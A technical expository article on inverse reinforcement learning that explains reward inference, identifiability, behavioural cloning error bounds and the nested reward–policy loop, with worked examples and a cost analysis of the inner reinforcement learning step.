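# The reinforcement learning problem inside inverse reinforcement learning: its cost and the ways to avoid it

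## What inverse reinforcement learning computes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control decisions, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer people's utility functions from their choices. In machine learning, the usual motive for IRL is that some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where a competent driver balances many aims at once and it is hard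 to write down exactly how much each should count.

### The forward problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode either stops after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $T$, or runs indefinitely. If it runs indefinitely, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the effective horizon.

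A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions from an expert's policy, and they contain no rewards. The forward problem is to find a good policy for a given reward.

A simple example is a robot with two states, a corridor and a charging dock, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes it from either place to the other. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the dock and 0 for each step it begins in the corridor, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The forward problem has a trivial solution, which is to move to the dock and then stay there.

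One more quantity describes what a policy does over time. The occupancy measure counts how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor in front makes the numbers sum to 1. If the robot starts in the corridor and follows the good policy, its occupancy is 0.1 on moving from the corridor and 0.9 on staying in the dock. Its expected discounted reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all state-action pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$, which comes to 9. Much of imitation learning relies on the fact that two policies with the same occupancy earn the same expected total under every reward, including one that nobody has written down. This holds because the total is linear in the occupancy.

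### A model of a noisy expert

The obvious model of an expert, in which they always take the best action, fits real data badly because people make mistakes, and the model assigns probability zero to any demonstration that contains one. Behaviour under this model also does not vary smoothly with the reward being estimated because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the best action typically jumps from one option to another as the reward changes.

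The common remedy is to assume the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so every set of demonstrations has positive probability. The bonus at each step is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy in the current state, $H_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$, where the temperature $\lambda$ sets how randomly the expert acts. We set $\lambda = 1$ for now.

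Write $Q(s,a)$ for the soft Q-function, the expected future reward plus entropy bonus after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally (bonus included) from then on. In state $s$ the expert chooses action probabilities to maximize $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) + H_\pi(s)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the softmax policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')},$$

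and the maximum itself equals $\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$. That is the value of being in state $s$. Putting it in for the value of the next state yields the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a').$$

With two actions and a temperature of 1, the expert chooses the better action with probability 0.73 if its $Q$-value is one unit higher, and 0.993 if it is five units higher. Under this model, mistakes become rarer as the value they lose grows. At other temperatures, the probabilities depend on $Q/\lambda$. A high temperature makes the choice closer to uniform, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero the expert's behavior approaches that of a flawless expert.

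Economists derived the same equations from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent doesn't randomize; it receives a private random shock to the utility of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks come from a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution (the standard distribution for the largest of many random draws), both models give the same soft Bellman equation and the same softmax policy, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. Neither model accounts for an expert who errs systematically. If a driver always brakes too late, a method built on either model will tend to infer that the driver prefers to brake late.

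### Many rewards behind one behaviour

The inverse problem is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, given the expert's demonstrations and either the transition rule or a way to sample from it. All such rewards form the feasible reward set, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterizing.

The set always has more than one member. If the expert is flawless, it includes the degenerate case of a constant reward, because all actions are then equally good and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The noisy model rules out a constant reward unless the expert acts at random, but adding a constant to any reward still doesn't change the predicted behavior. The following two rewards for the robot are a less obvious example.

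| | corridor, stay | corridor, move | dock, stay | dock, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

Reward A pays for time in the dock. Reward B pays on arrival, fines departure and is indifferent to everything else. They look like different goals, yet they produce identical behaviour, for a flawless robot and for a noisy one. The second comes from the first by reward shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same. Give each state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and set

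$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The table uses $\Phi = 10$ for the dock and 0 for the corridor. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that this kind of shaping preserves ordinary optimal policies, and that no other additive change is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the MDP. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a similar argument for softmax policies. Shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

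How large is the ambiguity? Cao and colleagues give a complete answer for the noisy expert when the policy and the transition rule are known perfectly. Choose any function $v(s)$ at all. There is then exactly one reward that has $v$ as its value function and the expert's policy as its optimal policy, namely

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

So one number per state remains free. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent entries because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The robot's reward has four entries, and its behaviour places two independent constraints on them.

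Real demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for finite horizons and very general state and action spaces, that the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on states and actions that the expert never visits. Doubling the reward doesn't change an optimal expert's behaviour, but it makes a noisy expert favour the best actions more strongly. Halving the temperature $\lambda$ has the same effect, so the reward's scale can be recovered only if $\lambda$ is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling together amount to multiplying the total reward along a trajectory by a positive constant and adding a constant.

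### Copying the expert without a reward

Behavioural cloning avoids this ambiguity by copying the expert's actions without inferring a reward. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and requires no interaction with the environment.

Its weakness is that the policy trains on the expert's states but acts in the states it reaches itself. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) lists several sources of the initial mistake: too few demonstrations, imperfect optimization, a policy class that cannot represent the expert, or information that the expert had and the learner lacks. One mistake can take the learner to a state absent from the demonstrations, where it has no expert actions to imitate and makes further mistakes, a problem known as compounding errors.

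*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it remains on the expert's path. Its first error then falls at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If every step from then on is lost, the loss is $T-t+1$ steps. Summing over $t$, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected loss of at most $T^2\epsilon$ (and never more than $T$). With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps over a horizon of 100 and about 18.8 over a horizon of 200.

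If a learner instead has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it reaches itself, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds its extra loss by $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra loss grows only linearly with $T$. With $u=1$, the two figures above fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But $u$ can be as large as $T$, for instance where one wrong turn ends in a ditch, and then this bound is no better than the quadratic one.

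Rajaraman and colleagues prove that when the transition rule is unknown, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits. When the transition rule is known and the expert is deterministic, they give an algorithm whose loss grows as $T^{3/2}$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) finds the same quadratic worst case for cloning in discounted problems, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$.

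Later work has improved these bounds in some settings and found much larger errors in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds that the dependence on the horizon can disappear with a logarithmic loss, under conditions on the rewards and the policy class. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems with continuous actions in which the learner's error grows exponentially with the horizon, although the system is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result covers every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from demonstrations alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can cloning from sufficiently spread-out demonstrations.

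### What a reward is good for

The best argument for learning a reward is that it can stay useful when the conditions in which the expert acted change. A policy copied from a driver contains the turn she takes at each junction. If a road on her route closes, the copied turns are useless, but a reward that weighs time against tolls still ranks the detours. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) quotes an older claim by Ng and colleagues that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Economists make a similar argument, known as the Lucas critique, that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a forecaster who has fitted only the old rules will mispredict. Cao and colleagues use it to explain why finding *some* reward that fits is often not enough.

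Suppose the door to the robot's dock now jams half the time on the way in. Under Reward A, the robot keeps trying until it gets through, and then stays. If Reward B gives 9 for the action "move" in the corridor, the robot receives it on every attempt, whether or not the door opens, and the best policy is to leave the dock and come back in repeatedly. If Reward B instead gave 9 for actually arriving, the two rewards would still agree on the best policy, because shaping terms attached to the transitions that occur preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics. Demonstrations with a working door can't establish which of these rewards is right. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different transition rules, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Without such variety, or an outside assumption about the form of the reward, there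 is much less reason to expect a learned reward to transfer to new dynamics.

Swamy and colleagues give two further reasons. First, a small class of plausible rewards narrows a large class of policies down to those that make sense for some goal. Second, IRL methods usually let the learner act in the environment during training, so it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes before deployment, which protects it against compounding errors. A reward alone doesn't provide this protection, because the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies equally to IRL without interaction.

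All of these benefits depend on finding a reward that fits the demonstrations. To check a proposed reward, one needs the probability that the softmax policy gives to each action the expert took, and computing that probability requires the soft Q-function. By the soft Bellman equation, the Q-function's value at one state depends on its values at the next states, and so on through every state the agent might reach. The formula of Cao and colleagues turns a policy directly into a reward, but it needs the expert's probability for every action in every state, and a finite set of demonstrations supplies these for few states. To cover the rest, one usually restricts the reward to a simple family and searches within it. Checking each candidate requires knowing what behaviour it produces, so one must solve the forward problem again each time the reward changes.

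## The nested loop, step by step

The simplest family of rewards to search is the linear one. Someone picks a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the toll paid or the minutes spent at each step, and the reward is their weighted sum $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. Inference then means finding the weights $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most probable under the softmax policy. The standard method is gradient ascent, which starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest.

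### The gradient of the likelihood

Write $V_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_\theta(s,a)$ for the soft value of a state. Under the softmax policy, the log-probability of an action is $Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$. The transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out. With the usual discounting, the log-likelihood averaged over the expert's demonstrations is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-V_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

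The soft Bellman equation replaces $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ with the reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Averaged over many demonstrations, that expected value equals the value of the state that actually came next, so it cancels the $V_\theta$ subtracted one step later. Only the value of the starting state survives:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

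This derivation comes from Gleave and Toyer, who point out that the cancellation is only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations, because their transitions may not match the true rule exactly. When $\gamma<1$, discounting also gives later actions less weight, so the formula isn't strictly the logarithm of a probability.

The first term is the reward the expert collects. Its gradient is $\mu_E$, the expert's expected discounted features, and one average over the data supplies it. The second term is the most reward plus entropy that any policy could collect:

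$$V_\theta(s_0)=\max_\pi\big\{\theta^\top\mu(\pi)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ stands for the expected discounted features of policy $\pi$ and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for its total discounted entropy bonus. A change in $\theta$ affects this maximum directly, through the reward, and indirectly, because the best policy changes. The envelope theorem says that the indirect effect is zero to first order. At a maximum, small changes of policy leave the objective flat. The gradient of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is therefore just $\mu(\pi_\theta)$, with the optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ held fixed, and

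$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta).$$

If the expert collects more of some feature than the current policy does, that feature's weight goes up. The envelope theorem removes the need to differentiate through the planner, which would mean tracking how every step of its calculation responds to $\theta$. But we still have to run the planner, because the second term contains the features of the policy that is optimal for the current weights.

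Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove the same formula for non-linear rewards such as neural networks, with the gradient of the reward in place of $\phi$. When the reward is linear, $L$ is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. For any fixed policy, the expression in curly brackets is linear in $\theta$, so its maximum over policies is convex. $L$ is concave because it subtracts this maximum from another linear function. Zeng and colleagues derive concavity differently, by showing that maximizing the likelihood is the dual of a moment-matching problem, in which the goal is to find the most random policy whose expected features equal the expert's. The weights $\theta$ are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, and the gradient is zero exactly when the features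 match.

The whole algorithm is short:

```
compute μ_E, the expert's average discounted features
choose starting weights θ
repeat
    inner loop:  solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward θ·φ
                 to obtain the policy π_θ
    run π_θ forward from the starting states to obtain μ(π_θ)
    outer loop:  θ ← θ + step size × (μ_E − μ(π_θ))
until μ_E and μ(π_θ) are close
return θ and π_θ
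```

With a finite horizon, the inner loop is a single pass backwards from the last step. With an infinite horizon, it applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the Q-function stops changing.

### A worked example

Suppose a diner chooses between café A and café B each day and picks café A 80% of the time. The only feature is entering café A, with weight $\theta$, so café A has reward $\theta$ and café B has reward 0. The choice doesn't affect anything later, so each Q-value equals the reward, and the model's probability of café A is $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. The gradient is 0.8 minus this probability. At $\theta=0$ the gradient is 0.3, and a step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.3. The probability is now 0.574 and the gradient 0.226, so the next step moves $\theta$ to 0.526. The steps shrink as $\theta$ approaches $\ln 4\approx1.386$, where the model's probability of café A is 0.8.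 This example needs almost no inner loop, because one formula gives the policy for every $\theta$.

Now add a second step in which the diner orders one of two dishes. Soup at café A has weight $w$, and the other three dishes have reward 0. She orders soup on 75% of her visits to café A, and there is no discounting. Being in café A is worth $\ln(1+e^w)$ and being in café B is worth $\ln2$, so the probability of choosing café A becomes

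$$\pi(A)=\frac{e^\theta(1+e^w)}{e^\theta(1+e^w)+2}.$$

We start from the previous answer, $\theta=\ln4$, with $w=0$. The model still picks café A 80% of the time, so the gradient for $\theta$ is zero. The diner has soup on $0.8\times0.75=0.6$ of all days and the model has it on $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, so the gradient for $w$ is 0.2. Steps of size 1 then give the following values.

| | $\theta$ | $w$ | chance of café A | chance of soup at café A | gradient for $\theta$ | gradient for $w$ |
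|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.386 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.200 |
| After one step | 1.386 | 0.200 | 0.816 | 0.550 | −0.016 | 0.151 |
| After two steps | 1.370 | 0.351 | 0.826 | 0.587 | −0.026 | 0.115 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

The first step changes only $w$, yet the chance of café A rises, because better soup makes the café worth more. The weight $\theta$, which fitted perfectly before, now has to come down. An algorithm that skipped the new solution and kept using the old probability for the first choice would settle at $\theta=\ln4$ and $w=\ln3$, and a diner with that reward would go to café A 89% of the time. Solving again in every round leads to $\theta=\ln2$ and $w=\ln3$, so the café itself is worth half of what the one-step calculation gave.

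This answer is unique only because the example fixes the other dishes' rewards at zero. Adding any amount to $\theta$ and subtracting the same amount from the rewards of both dishes at café A leaves the behaviour unchanged. This is the reward shaping described in the previous section.

This example has only four paths, so one could also find their probabilities by listing them all. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. At the final weights, these exponentials are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so the path to café A with soup has probability 6/10, or 60%. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon. The soft Bellman equation gives the same probabilities without listing the paths, by working backwards one state at a time.

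### The same loop in economics

Economists used this loop more than a decade before IRL was named. John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) studied a maintenance manager who decides each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state is the engine's mileage since its last replacement, and the unknown parameters include the cost of a replacement and how fast running costs rise with mileage. An engine kept this month will have more mileage next month, so changing the estimated running cost at high mileage also changes the predicted decisions at low mileage.

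Rust's method is the nested fixed-point algorithm. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an outer hill-climbing loop that searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood, and an inner computation that solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial set of parameters. The solution is called a "fixed point" because substituting it into the right-hand side of the equation returns the same Q-function. In the general version, the parameters can also include those of the transition rule and sometimes the discount factor.

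*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient of Rust's likelihood and finds the same difference between the expert's expected features and the model's. It concludes that, for linear rewards, the nested fixed-point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL (the method derived above) are equivalent, and that both need the optimal soft Q-function at every gradient step.

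This equivalence rests on the one from the previous section, between private shocks and an entropy bonus. The main step of Kang's proof concerns the value of reaching a state before its shocks are known. In that state the agent will take the action with the largest $Q_a+\varepsilon_a$. Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, so that $\Pr(\varepsilon_a\le x)=\exp(-e^{-(x+c)})$, where $c\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The largest total is below $x$ only if all of them are, so the probabilities multiply:

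$$\Pr\big(\max_a\,[Q_a+\varepsilon_a]\le x\big)=\prod_a\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+c-Q_a)}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-(x+c)}\sum_a e^{Q_a}\Big).$$

The maximum has the same Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. This shift is therefore the expected value of the maximum, and also the value of the state under the entropy bonus.

Applying the envelope theorem again gives the choice probabilities. Raising $Q_a$ slightly raises the maximum by the same amount when the agent picks $a$, and has no effect otherwise. The derivative of the expected maximum with respect to $Q_a$ is therefore the probability of picking $a$, and differentiating $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$ gives the softmax. Both models pass the same value back to earlier states, so they have the same soft Bellman equation. That equation has a single solution when $\gamma<1$, so they also have the same Q-function and policy. If the shocks have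 a nonzero mean, all Q-values shift by the same constant and the choices don't change.

The extra value still means something different in each model. In café B, where both dishes have reward 0, the diner's expected value is $\ln2\approx0.69$. In the model with an entropy bonus, this is a reward for choosing at random, while in the model with private shocks, it is what she gains by ordering whichever dish she fancies that day. Rawat and Rust prefer the second reading because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. The choice of reading affects any estimate of welfare, because the 0.69 counts as utility from the food only under the second reading.

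### A game between a policy and a reward

One can also arrive at the nested loop without a likelihood. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat a large family of imitation methods as games between two players with opposed interests. In the version relevant to IRL, the reward player chooses a reward $f$ from some class to make the expert outperform the learner by as much as possible, and the policy player chooses a policy to close the gap:

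$$\min_\pi\max_f\;J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. If a policy's gap is at most $\epsilon$ for every $f$ in the class, and the true reward belongs to the class, then the policy is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the expert under the true reward, whichever member of the class that is. The learner never has to identify it. It does have to be able to evaluate the payoff, and *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes that this is impossible when the reward depends on a context hidden from the learner.

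For linear rewards, the payoff is $\theta^\top(\mu_E-\mu(\pi))$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the feature difference $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. The loop in the pseudocode is one way to play this game, with an entropy bonus for the policy player.

The method fails if each player picks the best reply to the other's last move. This happens in the earlier example of a single choice of café if $\theta$ is limited to between −1 and 1 and there is no entropy bonus. When the policy always picks café B, the expert picks café A more often than the policy does, so the best reward is $\theta=1$. The best policy for that reward always picks café A, which is more often than the expert does, so $\theta$ flips to −1 and the policy returns to café B. The cycle never ends, and the policy picks café A 50% of the time on average instead of 80%.

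To avoid this, one player has to take the whole history into account. It uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average result over many rounds is nearly as good as that of the best single choice in hindsight. The other player can still make a best response. The two ways to assign these roles are named after the variables in the constrained optimization problem above, where the policy is the primal variable and the reward weights are the dual variables.

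| | Reward player | Policy player |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | No-regret step, using all policies so far | Best response to the latest reward |
| Primal | Best response to the latest policy | No-regret step, using all rewards so far |

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the dual form, as do most later IRL algorithms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses the primal form.

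A short calculation shows why the primal form succeeds. Write $U(\pi,f)$ for the payoff, let $f_i$ be the best response to the policy $\pi_i$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that picks one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ at random at the start of each episode. Then

$$\max_f U(\bar\pi,f)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i U(\pi_i,f_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i U(\pi_E,f_i)+R_N\;=\;R_N.$$

The first inequality holds because no single reward can do better against all the policies than a separate best response to each. The second holds because the policy player's average regret is $R_N$, and the expert's policy is one of the fixed policies used to measure that regret. The gap between the expert and itself is zero, so the bound is $R_N$, which tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

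In each round, the reward player's part is easy if rewards are linear. For example, if the weight vector has length at most 1, the best response points along $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. The policy player's part is a reinforcement learning problem in both the dual and primal forms. In the dual form, the policy player finds the best policy for the latest reward. In the primal form, a standard no-regret step finds the policy that maximizes the average of all the rewards so far plus an entropy bonus, and that average is itself a reward. Swamy and colleagues stress in their 2023 paper that the algorithm solves a full forward problem in every round either way. Adversarial imitation methods, discussed later under single-loop optimization, use partial policy updates instead.

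The game's guarantee covers the policy, not the reward. Without an entropy bonus, a reward of zero everywhere is optimal for the reward player. It always gives a payoff of 0, and no reward can guarantee more against a policy player who can copy the expert.

### A linear program with no inner loop

One early formulation escapes the loop altogether. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first consider a flawless expert whose action in every state is known, along with the transition rule. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $r$ with one entry per state. If $P_E$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, the value of following that policy from each state is

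$$V=(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}r.$$

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi_E(s))\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Since $V$ is linear in $r$, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown reward, and a standard linear program can handle them all at once. The matrix inverse doesn't depend on $r$, so it only has to be computed once. This method evaluates only the expert's fixed policy, so it avoids the nested loop's search for the best policy under each new reward.

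For the robot in the previous section, let the corridor have reward $x$ and the dock reward $y$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the good policy is worth $10y$ from the dock and $x+9y$ from the corridor. Both states give the condition $10y\ge x+9y$, or $y\ge x$. Many rewards satisfy it, including the useless $x=y$. Ng and Russell choose among them by maximizing the margin between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty on large rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the program returns 1 for the dock and −1 for the corridor.

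The margin rule is a convention, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports it over other ways of choosing a reward. The bigger obstacle is that a noisy expert may violate the inequalities, and demonstrations rarely show an action for every state. The economists Hotz and Miller had already published a related shortcut for noisy experts in 1993, which estimates the expert's choice probabilities from data before inferring a reward. When the expert is known only through sampled trajectories, Ng and Russell go back to finding the best policy for each candidate reward.

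## What the inner loop costs

One run of the nested loop can solve the forward problem hundreds of times, and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes the alternation between reward and policy as a major bottleneck in IRL. A learner that knows the transition rule can solve the forward problem by computation alone, but one that doesn't must act in the environment to find out where its actions lead. Stopping the inner loop early reduces both computation and interactions, but it can distort the learned reward.

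### Computation with a known transition rule

With an infinite horizon, the usual inner loop is soft value iteration, which repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equation. Each sweep visits every state-action pair and averages over the possible next states. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $m$ possible next states per pair, a sweep takes about $|S||A|m$ operations. Kang gives $|S||A|$, which leaves out the averaging. If any state can follow any other, $m=|S|$ and the number of operations grows with the square of the number of states.

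The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor. Suppose two guesses for the Q-function differ by at most $\Delta$ at every state and action. Their values of $\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ differ by a factor of at most $e^\Delta$, so the logarithms differ by at most $\Delta$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma\Delta$. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error by a factor of a million takes at most 132 sweeps when $\gamma=0.9$, 1,375 when $\gamma=0.99$ and 13,809 when $\gamma=0.999$, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. The outer loop repeats this computation for every reward update.

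The number of states is usually the biggest problem. Physical quantities such as angles and speeds are continuous, so soft value iteration needs a grid. A grid with 10 points for each of $d$ state variables has $10^d$ states. The following table assumes 10 actions, 10 possible next states per state-action pair, $\gamma=0.99$ and 200 reward updates.

| State variables | Grid states | Total operations | Time at 10 billion operations per second |
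|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $2.75\times10^{9}$ | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | $2.75\times10^{11}$ | 28 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | $2.75\times10^{13}$ | 46 minutes |
| 8 | 100 million | $2.75\times10^{15}$ | 3.2 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | $2.75\times10^{19}$ | 87 years |

An arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, already has 12 state variables. Parallel hardware could make the last row feasible, but the Q-function alone would fill about 80 terabytes, and 10 points per joint angle is very coarse. Doubling the resolution would multiply the number of states by $2^{12}=4096$. This exponential growth in $d$ is the curse of dimensionality. Kang lists several ways to reduce the problem, including merging similar states and approximating the value function with a neural network, and concludes that they extend the range of feasible problems without changing the scaling. In practice,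 neural networks work for simulated robots with more than 12 state variables, but then nothing guarantees that the inner loop has reached the solution.

Demonstrations from several environments narrow down the reward, as the first section explained, but they also multiply the computation, because each environment has its own forward problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses, in each round, the dynamics under which to observe the expert. In the standard version, each gradient step requires one reinforcement learning solution and one batch of trajectories for every distinct set of dynamics chosen so far. With 5 environments, 20 rounds and 100 gradient steps per round, that could mean 9,000 solutions, plus 5 more per round for the policies the method returns.

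Nested searches over rewards also take a lot of compute for language models. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) designs rewards for training language-model agents. It has the same nested structure as inverse reinforcement learning, though it doesn't infer the rewards from an expert. Each outer step trains eight policies, one per proposed reward, and a search takes 5 to 16 outer steps, so it needs 40 to 128 inner training runs. On mathematics tasks, each outer step takes about $7$ to $9\times10^{19}$ floating-point operations. Proposing four rewards per step instead of eight halved the compute without reducing performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

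### Interactions with an unknown transition rule

A learner that doesn't know the transition rule could estimate it from data, but any errors in the estimate carry over into the Q-function. It could instead solve the forward problem by trial and error, but Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that this can take a number of interactions exponential in the horizon. For both the primal and the dual form of the game, they construct a problem in which the learner needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to find a policy whose total reward falls short of the expert's by less than half the maximum possible.

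Their hard instance, adapted from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis, is a tree in which each action leads down its own branch and the episode ends at a leaf after $T$ steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward is 1 at the expert's leaf.

With 2 actions and 20 steps, the tree has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. An episode takes 20 interactions and tests one leaf. Because there is no reward along the way, a failed episode rules out only that leaf. A learner that tries the paths in random order without repeating any needs about 524,000 episodes on average, or 10.5 million interactions, and at most twice that. After 1,000 episodes, its chance of having found the reward is about 0.1%. Each extra step doubles the number of leaves, so a horizon of 40 gives more than a trillion.

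In the dual form, the learner must do a new search of this kind for each new reward. In the primal form, it maximizes the average of all rewards so far, so more than one leaf can have a nonzero reward. Suppose the game starts with a reward at an arbitrary leaf, and the reward player then picks the expert's leaf twice. The average reward is then 1/3 at the arbitrary leaf and 2/3 at the expert's. A learner that stops at the first reward it finds may end up with the smaller one, so it still has to search the rest of the tree.

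The outer loop is easy in this tree because, once the learner has taken any path other than the expert's, the candidate reward that best separates the two paths is the true one. The only difficulty is finding the path that collects that reward. The tree has exponentially many states, so the theorem does not rule out algorithms that scale polynomially with the number of states.

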